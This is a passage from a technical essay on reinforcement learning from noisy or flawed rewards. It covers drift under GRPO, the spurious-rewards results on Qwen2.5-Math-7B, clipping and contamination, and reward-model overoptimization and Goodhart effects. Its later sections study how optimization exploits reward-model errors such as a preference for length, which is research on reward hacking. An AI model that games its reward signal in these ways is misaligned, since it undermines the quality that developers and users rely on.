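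The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning, because σ also enters the formula. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.19 for the checker that rejects 70% of right programs and 0.44 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong ones, so the formula predicts an initial push 2.3 times as strong with the stricter checker. The difference should be smaller in groups of eight, since nearly three-quarters of the stricter checker's groups would contain no accepted program and so provide no learning signal. Still, the stricter checker produced the larger gain.

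### How far a policy drifts

The policy can drift even when its average update is zero. In the earlier example with two answers, A and B, the policy's only parameter is z, the log-odds of A. At each step the policy writes one answer and receives a reward of +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. With a step size of 0.1, z moves up or down by 0.1 × (1 − p) if the answer was A and by 0.1 × p if it was B, where p is the probability of A.

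At p = 0.5, every move changes the logit z by 0.05, up or down. After 400 independent moves of that size, the standard deviation of z would be 0.05 × √400 = 1. The moves shrink slightly as p leaves the middle, so the actual figure is about 0.95. Logits of −1 and +1 correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so a policy that began at 50–50 will typically end up between those probabilities. Nothing about the answers caused the change, and a second run would be just as likely to go the other way.

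Group normalization makes the squared advantages in a group average 1 whenever the scores differ at all, so random errors of a thousandth of a point cause as much drift as random errors of a whole point.

The step size of 0.1 is only illustrative. A real learning rate applies to millions or billions of weights, and there is no simple way to convert between the two. Real training also visits each prompt only a few times. The Python experiment made two passes with groups of eight, so each problem got 16 scored programs. That is far too few for much drift in a choice that comes up in only one problem. Habits that recur across many prompts, such as how to open an answer, get many more random pushes.

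### Does one answer take over?

The Wright–Fisher model is the standard model of this kind of movement in population genetics. The population has a fixed size, and each member of a new generation copies the gene of a randomly chosen parent. Even if no variant of the gene has an advantage, the variants' shares fluctuate until only one variant is left, which is called fixation. A variant's chance of being the one left equals its initial share.

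Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply this model to GRPO when all right answers receive the same reward. They conclude that the policy drifts among these answers until one answer, or a small subset, dominates. In their toy simulation with 12 possible answers, eight of them right, the median run reached fixation after about 4,700 steps with batches of 16 samples. With batches of 64, no run did so within 5,000 steps. They counted a run as fixed once a single answer had a probability of at least 75% and its family of similar answers at least 90%, so a run counted as fixed could still drift away from that answer later.

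The prediction of a permanent takeover depends on an assumption about the noise. In the appendix, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add random steps to the *probability*, and these steps average zero. But a policy-gradient step changes the weights, and in the two-answer policy this makes the random steps average zero in the *logit* instead. The two versions differ little near 50–50 and a lot near certainty.

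In the Wright–Fisher model, the variance of a step in probability is proportional to p(1 − p). In the two-answer policy, it is proportional to p³(1 − p)³, because converting a logit step to a probability step multiplies the variance by p²(1 − p)². A typical step at p = 0.99 is a fifth of its size at p = 0.5 in the Wright–Fisher model, and less than a hundredth in the two-answer policy. Rad and colleagues add Wright–Fisher noise to their equations. They include the logit-to-probability conversion in the average push but not in the noise.

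*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the general rule that the logit of the answer just written moves in proportion to one minus that answer's probability. In the example above, if A has a probability of 99%, the policy writes A on about 99 of every 100 steps, and each of those steps changes A's logit by only 0.001. When the policy writes B instead, B's logit changes by 0.099.

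The policy therefore slows down as it nears certainty, but it never settles. A random process with bounded steps that average zero either converges to a finite value or eventually swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The logit can't converge to a finite value, because its steps vanish only as p approaches 0 or 1, where the logit is infinite. So the policy will eventually return to 50–50 from any point, although the average wait is infinite.

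The two-answer policy also drifts to one answer more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model. If the Wright–Fisher model starts at 50–50 with the same amount of noise as the policy, one answer takes over completely after about 2,200 steps on average. The policy takes about 2,400 steps on average before either answer reaches 90%, about 24,000 to reach 99% and about 210,000 to reach 99.9%.

The disagreement also appears in the averages. Near certainty, a rise in the logit adds less probability than an equal fall removes, so noise that leaves the average logit unchanged pulls the average probability back toward the middle. For a related algorithm, natural policy gradient, *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives a "mutation" term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, that pushes the policy away from always choosing the same action. Noise that leaves the average probability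 unchanged instead pushes the average logit further from the middle. In the log-ratio equation of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, an extra term widens the lead of whichever answer is already more common.

With the changed assumption, the claim that one answer takes over for good no longer holds, at least for this simple policy. Instead, after a very long time, the policy will spend nearly all its time close to certainty, sometimes on A and sometimes on B. In a real training run of limited length, this may look just like settling on one answer. The logit version is not exact for a neural network either, because updates change shared weights that affect the logits in complicated ways.

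### Diversity among equally rewarded answers

Even a perfect checker gives every right answer a 1, so its scores don't distinguish one right answer from another. The closest large-scale evidence on what equal scores do is therefore how the variety of a policy's right answers changes during training. Researchers often find that training with checkers raises the share of problems a model solves on the first try but narrows the range of solutions it produces.

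Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar blame neutral drift, but Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, blame a systematic push toward the more common right answers. Suppose a policy writes right answer X 40% of the time, right answer Y 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. With a perfect checker and large groups, X and Y both have an advantage of about +0.82. But the policy writes X twice as often, so X's logit gets twice the total push, and its lead over Y grows. Lochab and colleagues prove that the expected change in the log-ratio of two right answers is proportional to their shared advantage times the difference between their probabilities.

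Rarer answers eventually drop out of the samples. In a group of eight samples, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears less than 1% of the time, and training can't reinforce an answer that isn't sampled. In a toy experiment with three right answers, the one that was most likely at the start came to dominate. When all three started out equally likely, chance differences in early sampling determined which one dominated.

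The two accounts rest on different kinds of update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that the probabilities of answers with equal rewards grow by the same percentage, which would keep X twice as probable as Y apart from noise. This is correct for an update whose step size is measured by the change in the probability distribution, but an ordinary gradient step on separate logits favours the more common answer. Rad and colleagues derive both versions and also find that, with ordinary steps and a positive J, the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up dominating.

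That systematic push vanishes where the scores are fresh noise. It is proportional to the average advantage of right answers, and when J is zero, every answer has an average advantage of zero. X's lead over Y is then as likely to shrink as to grow at any step. Much of the diversity loss seen with accurate checkers may therefore come from a mechanism that is absent when scores are random, and the speed of that loss is a poor guide to the speed of neutral drift.

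Lochab and colleagues' language-model experiments can't separate the two mechanisms. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or their own method, UCPO, which gives extra weight to rare correct answers. They averaged two measures over five benchmarks: Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one try, and Pass@64, the share solved at least once in 64 tries.

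| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO raised the share of problems solved within 64 tries by 3.5 to 4.8 points, but lowered single-try accuracy by about 2 points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the others. Its right answers were also more varied. On average, 21.5% of the mathematical expressions in a right answer did not appear in the model's other right answers to the same problem, compared with 18.2% for GRPO. GRPO evidently concentrates on fewer solutions than it has to, whether through drift or a systematic push. Measuring diversity during training with a J of zero would test drift more directly, but Rad and colleagues report only single-try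 accuracy for their run at that value.

### What the KL penalty and group size change

In the model of Rad and colleagues, a KL penalty counters drift by pulling the policy's share of wrong answers toward the reference model's share. When J is zero, nothing opposes that pull on average, so the balance point is exactly the reference share. When J is negative, the balance point is higher, but still short of total collapse.

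The policy keeps taking random steps around this balance point. Larger groups make the steps smaller because each step averages over more answers. Rad and colleagues put the typical size of the fluctuations at one over the square root of the group size. In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, a policy trained with groups of eight would typically be between 41% and 59% after 400 steps, compared with 27% to 73% for single samples.

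With the penalty, the long-run spread depends on η/(βG), where η is the step size, β is the penalty coefficient and G is the group size. The results below are for the two-answer policy with a step size of 0.1 and a 50–50 reference model.

| β | Answers per step | Long-run behaviour of the probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | typically between 44% and 56% |
| 0.1 | 1 | typically between 31% and 69% |
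| 0.01 | 8 | typically between 28% and 72% |
| 0.01 | 1 | above 90% or below 10% about 85% of the time |

In the last row, the penalty is too weak to keep the policy near the reference model, even though the balance point is still 50–50. The penalty also takes roughly 400 steps to have an effect when β is 0.1 and 4,000 when β is 0.01, so a short run with a weak penalty will drift almost as if there were no penalty.

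Larger groups reduce the noise but not a systematic push, so they also make small departures from chance more important. Drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the two-answer case near 50–50, with normalized scores and no KL penalty, the push overtakes the typical drift after about 1/(J²G) steps. A checker with a balanced accuracy of 51% has a J of 0.02, so in groups of eight, its slight preference for right answers overtakes the drift after about 310 steps. A checker at 49% would slightly prefer wrong answers, and that preference would overtake the drift equally soon.

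The same arithmetic applies to a bias unrelated to correctness. A judge that accepts 51% of long answers and 49% of short ones would look random on almost any benchmark, but after a few hundred steps its bias toward length would move the policy more than its randomness does.

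## Why random rewards sometimes raised test scores

Neutral drift predicts that random rewards will leave test scores about where they started, as they did in the Python experiment. But scores rose substantially in the best-known experiment with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards decided by a coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

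### Five rewards for the same model

All the runs used GRPO with groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty. They differed only in the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 instead of 0. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| An answer gets a 1 if | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| it matches the answer key | +29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| it matches a common answer that is known to be wrong | +24.1 |
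| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it contains a boxed final answer | +13.8 |

Of the flawed reward rules, only the coin toss gives a new random result each time. The others are stable, so a policy can learn to satisfy them. Even a wrong label can reward mostly sound reasoning if it is close to the right answer.

Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether the checker randomly rewarded 70%, 50%, 30% or only 0.1% of answers, though the speed of improvement varied. When it rewarded no answers, every advantage was zero and the model did not change.

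The gain depended on both the model and the test. Random rewards did not clearly help the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a contest held after all these models were released, the four flawed rewards changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### More answers written as code

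Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of an answer and then predicts the program's output, because it cannot run code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

Most of the improvement came on problems where the model switched from prose to code. After 150 steps of random rewards, it solved 78 more of the 500 problems than at the start. Accuracy on the 142 problems where it switched rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, a net gain of 64 problems. On the 268 problems that it answered in code both times, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%.

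Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly by making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code is probably not the only useful habit involved, because rewarding the Qwen model for avoiding repetition helped too.

This explains how the model could improve, but not why a coin toss would make it write more code.

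### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is *clipping*, which GRPO inherited from PPO. Clipping limits how far training can change a token's probability before the policy writes new answers. In these runs, the policy wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and the algorithm then made eight updates with 128 answers each. By the later updates, the policy had changed slightly since writing the answers.

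Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With an advantage of A, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

to the objective, where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Here ε was 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, its term is constant and no longer pushes the policy. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

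| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative advantage | no push | push down | push down |
| Average with random rewards | up | zero | down |

Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally strong on average, so their updates cancel when the probability ratio is inside the clipping range. Outside that range, clipping removes the updates that would move the ratio further away and leaves only those that move it back.

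Clipping favours tokens that are already likely, even though it sets every token's limits at 20% above and below its old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore push it back up after a large fall but never back down after a rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can push it in either direction. However, its upper limit is slightly closer than its lower one in logarithms (0.18 against 0.22), so random steps will reach the upper limit more often, and clipping will push the token down more often than up.

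Group normalization can't produce this bias by itself, because the average advantage under random rewards is zero with or without it.

When Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards and clipping, the average probability of the policy's tokens rose, and accuracy improved consistently across repeated runs. Without clipping, the average probability stayed about constant, and accuracy did not improve on average. The runs without clipping are hard to interpret. When the researchers removed clipping from the code, results varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. When they instead made a single update per batch, so that ρ was always 1, accuracy was steadier, but the policy received only an eighth as many updates.

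Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping and add that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

### Conflicting results on clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same model. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, which uses regression to fit the policy to differences in reward. Neither algorithm uses clipping. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping. GRPO raised accuracy in one run and lowered it in another that differed only in the random seed.

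Oertell and colleagues also tested a problem with no language model, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, but the plain policy gradient did not. This is the clearest evidence that the update rule can sharpen a policy even when the rewards carry no information. The researchers attribute the unexpected changes in accuracy to shortcuts in the algorithms, such as clipping and normalization.

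Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. They repeated the coin-toss experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and got close to the opposite result. Accuracy could decline with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. From this rate, they derive that the ordinary part of the update is at least about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

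The bound alone can't rule out clipping as the cause of the gains, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out. A correction one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match its accumulated effect after about 17², or 290, independent updates, and 300 training steps of eight updates each give 2,400. The real correction may be much smaller than the bound allows, or inconsistent in direction, but the calculation doesn't show whether it is. The training runs are stronger evidence against clipping as the cause.

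The two groups disagree about accuracy but largely agree about how clipping affects the policy. Chen and colleagues measured *entropy*, which is higher the more widely a policy spreads its probability across answers.

| Measured under random rewards | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Shao and colleagues | rises consistently | no gain on average, large variation |
| Accuracy, Chen and colleagues | can fall | often rises |
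| Average token probability, Shao and colleagues | rises | about constant |
| Entropy, Chen and colleagues | falls | rises |

The rise in entropy without clipping agrees with the earlier example of a drifting two-answer policy, in which noise pulls the average probability back from near certainty. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for their update rule. Random rewards lower the expected entropy when both answers have probabilities between 17.6% and 82.4%, and raise it when the policy is more lopsided.

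Accuracy rose in some runs where entropy fell and in others where entropy rose, so lower entropy does not necessarily make a policy more accurate. The disagreement about accuracy might come from the small number of runs or from differences in software and prompts, to which this model is unusually sensitive.

Clipping can also help simply by making training steadier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker's marks were partly random and training used no clipping. Restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points. The checker was still better than chance, so steadier training may explain the gain.

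### Did the model remember the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the random-reward gain and attributed it to *contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
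|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, it answered 2.0% correctly under the same conditions. The model had clearly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

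Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with five or ten steps of calculation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for near misses, steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. They conclude that the model's strength in mathematics cannot explain the gains on MATH-500, because that strength should also have helped on the new problems.

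That conclusion goes a little too far, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are long calculations with answers that run to many decimal places, so a habit that helps on word problems may not help on them. The model also gave its tokens lower probabilities there, typically about 0.5 on ten-step problems, and the researchers themselves say that clipping amplifies such tokens much less than tokens at 0.85. Their explanation in fact depends on clipping, which reinforces the remembered solutions that contamination has made likely.

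Contamination alone doesn't explain the gains either. Qwen2.5-7B could complete a fifth of the MATH-500 problems, yet random rewards did not clearly help it. It already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and those answers were less accurate than its others (39.9% against 61.5%). Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which recall of stored answers can't explain. But when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code, so its choice of method seems to depend on familiar wording.

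In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. They tracked *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. During training on wrong labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to find which layers restored the newly correct answers. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this part of the network.

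This study provides less evidence about random rewards than its title suggests, because its perplexity measurements come from training on wrong labels, which are fixed and carry some information. Yan and colleagues also count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model that had switched to a better method would produce the same pattern. One of the two benchmarks with the largest improvements was MinervaMath, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 1 of 272 problems in Wu and colleagues' test.

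### A low starting score

Part of the 21.4-point gain reflects a low starting score. Before training, Qwen scored 49.4% with its default prompt. When Shao and colleagues replaced that prompt with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only 2 points below the 70.8% it reached with the default prompt after training on random rewards.

Wu and colleagues found something similar with the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. The base model had never learned to use one and did much better without it. Most of the apparent gain from training was a return to the level the model could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

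A low baseline makes the result much less mysterious, because training only had to shift the model from a poor way of answering to a better one it already used most of the time. It does not explain why random rewards moved the policy at all.

### Gains in other strong models

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the given problems, regardless of model family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly attributes such odd results to how well the model fits the task before training.

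The main example is a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. The updates then grew out of control, and accuracy collapsed at around step 150. With clipping, the model made similar gains, and the researchers reported no such collapse. On harder AIME problems, the Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without a clear trend. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little on MATH-500.

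These results show the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues say that both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

Their theory of why strong models benefit has a more serious gap. It measures how much of the push toward right answers is lost when a coin toss replaces a perfect checker. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the expected loss is c(G − c)/G. In groups of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when either fourteen or two are right, so weak models can have a small loss too. The expected push toward right answers under a coin toss is also zero, whatever the value of c. The formula can help explain why scores fluctuate less for a model that is nearly always right, but not why they would rise.

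### Sharpening in a region at chance

Random scores carry no information about which answers are right, so any consistent change in the policy has to come from the update rule and from what the policy already does. With clipping, the policy's common habits most likely become more common, which helps if those habits suit the problems in the region.

The effect can be substantial. If the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would alone have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase is nearly half the observed gain. If the two accuracies had been reversed, the same rise in code use would have lowered overall accuracy from 39.5% to 29.4%.

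The same reasoning applies to style. Under random scores, a stock opening the policy uses in 85% of its answers could become nearly universal, while one it uses in 2% would not be amplified this way. Clipping is therefore more likely to make existing mannerisms uniform than to introduce new ones.

These experiments simulated a checker that guessed on every prompt, with a new coin toss for every answer. The closest real case is a judge that samples its verdicts. A learned preference model is less similar because it normally makes the same error each time it scores the same answer.

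## Fixed errors: what optimization selects for

Scoring an answer repeatedly averages out noise that changes with each scoring, but not a fixed error. Drawing more answers doesn't help either, because each one gives the policy another chance to produce text that the reward model overrates. The error then pushes the policy in the same direction every time that text is scored.

Fixed errors can have random origins. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For the better answer to a typical chat prompt, the ten scores had a variance of 3.81, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance is harmless because one model may score every answer higher than another, which doesn't affect the gap between the better and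 the worse answer. But the gap also varied across the ten models, with an average variance of 2.37 in chat and 0.09 in reasoning.

A developer who trains with one of the ten reward models keeps that model's random errors for the whole run. In a toy example with three possible answers and one random error per answer, Banerjee and colleagues found a 39% chance that optimization would leave the policy worse than it started. The variances also don't capture errors that all ten models share, such as a preference for length that comes from the training data.

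### The covariance rule

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows which properties of the answers a fixed set of scores will change. Let f(y) be any property of an answer, such as its length, or a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Let E₀ be an average over the reference model's answers and E* an average over the optimal policy's answers. Then

E*[f] = E₀[f · exp(r/β)] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

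Shifting all the scores so that they average zero changes nothing, because the shift cancels. If the scores are then small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, the denominator is close to 1, and

E*[f] − E₀[f] ≈ Cov₀(f, r) / β

To first order, the change in any property of the answers is its covariance with the score, divided by β. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the property tend to score higher. Banerjee and colleagues' equations lead to the same rule for a policy that has to stay very close to the reference model.

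The score's covariance with itself is its variance, so the proxy reward rises by that variance divided by β. The covariance between correctness and the score is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers, where p is the share of right answers. If those averages are equal but longer answers score higher, the policy's answers get longer without becoming more or less correct. Fresh noise doesn't depend on the text, so its expected covariance with every property of the text is zero.

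A pair accuracy of 50% does not guarantee zero covariance. Suppose the right answers score 10 and 0 and the wrong ones 2 and 1. Half the pairs are ranked correctly, but right answers average 5 and wrong ones 1.5, so training will at first raise the share of right answers.

### Where first order fails

In the earlier example with four equally likely answers, the reward model gives one point per hundred words. Right and wrong answers both average 2.5 points, so correctness has zero covariance with the score. The rule predicts that the average length will rise from 250 words by 125/β words.

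| β | Average length, first-order estimate | Average length, exact | Share of right answers if the longest is right | Share of right answers if the longest is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 275 | 275 | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 313 | 308 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 375 | 349 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 384 | 87% | 13% |

The rule is nearly exact at β = 5, but at β = 0.5 it predicts an average answer length of 500 words, which is impossible because the longest answer has 400. It also fails to predict a large change in correctness at β = 0.5.

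The change in correctness comes from the next term in the expansion, which is the covariance between the property and the squared distance of the score from its average, divided by 2β². When right and wrong answers have the same average score, the group with more widely spread scores therefore gains probability. For example, right answers that score 4 and 1 gain probability over wrong answers that score 3 and 2, because the exponential raises the weight of the 4 by more than it lowers the weight of the 1.

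The rule is also exact for very small changes in 1/β if one recalculates the covariance for the policy at that value of 1/β. The covariance, like pair accuracy, changes as the policy's answers change.

### The best of 16

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is a simpler optimizer than the KL-penalized policy. Suppose the score in some region is pure error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 16 such scores averages about 1.77, but the selected answer is no better than a random one because the score is unrelated to quality.

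Now suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the score is √2, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of the 2.5 comes from quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that in general the share from quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score.

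| What the score consists of | Pair accuracy | Score of the selected answer | True quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Quality plus error with a standard deviation of 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Quality plus error with a standard deviation of 3 | 60% | 5.58 | 0.56 |
| Error only, with a standard deviation of 1 | 50% | 1.77 | 0 |

The same arithmetic applies to a cue such as length. If the pure-error score correlates with length at 0.7, the selected answer will on average be 0.7 × 1.77, or about 1.2, standard deviations longer than a random one.

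If the reward model scores each answer only once, fresh noise gives the same table as fixed errors. The results differ when it scores each answer repeatedly. In the second row, averaging 16 scores per answer would raise the true quality of the selected answer from 1.25 to 1.71 if the error were fresh, but would change nothing if it were fixed.

The KL divergence is also the same in every row. Gao and colleagues use the standard formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. For 16 answers, it gives 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), whether the policy gains nothing or 1.77.

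### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors rarely take extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens when they do so more often. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

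Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains about 15, with a divergence of just 0.0003 nats. If the errors were exponentially distributed instead, a gain of 15 would require at least 12 nats.

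Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there is a policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, and the policy is no better than the reference model, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 therefore avoids it.

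The result for light-tailed errors is much more encouraging but needs a stronger assumption. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. With independence, the exponential of the score splits into a quality factor and an error factor, and the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. At a given β, the policy is therefore as good as it would be with a perfect reward model, though it moves further from the reference model than it would with a perfect one.

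Optimization can stop improving quality even when the reward model's errors average zero. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution and the score is exact, except for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, which get an unbiased normal error with a variance of 4. Among answers that score at least 4, average quality is only about 0.32, compared with 4.2 for a perfect reward model. Nearly all of them are middling answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers are much rarer. As the threshold rises, the normal formula gives a limit of 1 for average quality, the top of the range with errors, rather than the zero stated by Kwa and colleagues. Quality still stops improving at that limit. An optimizer can thus end up in the one region where the reward model is unreliable, even if the model is perfect everywhere else.

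Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

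These tests suggest that the tails are light, but they covered only two models and one search method, so extreme scores may exist elsewhere. If the tails are light, the declines in true reward that other researchers have measured must come mainly from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured such declines in 2022, and their curves are still the usual starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimized a policy against each proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the true reward:

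- for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning with PPO, d(a − b·log d)

With both best-of-n sampling and PPO, true reward rises at first and then falls. It peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at log d = a/b − 1 for PPO. In the PPO runs, a was about the same for every reward model and b shrank as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

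A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, regardless of model size.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because with such noise true reward always rises with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The covariance rule implies that, along the path of KL-penalized optima, true reward stops rising exactly when its covariance with the score, measured on the policy's current answers, reaches zero. At that point the reward model is no better than guessing as a guide to improving the policy, however accurate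 it was at the start, and beyond that point its scores are misleading. PPO doesn't follow that path exactly, but the same reasoning should roughly apply.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy gets higher scores on new prompts too.

### What newer experiments add

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

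√min(log M, K)

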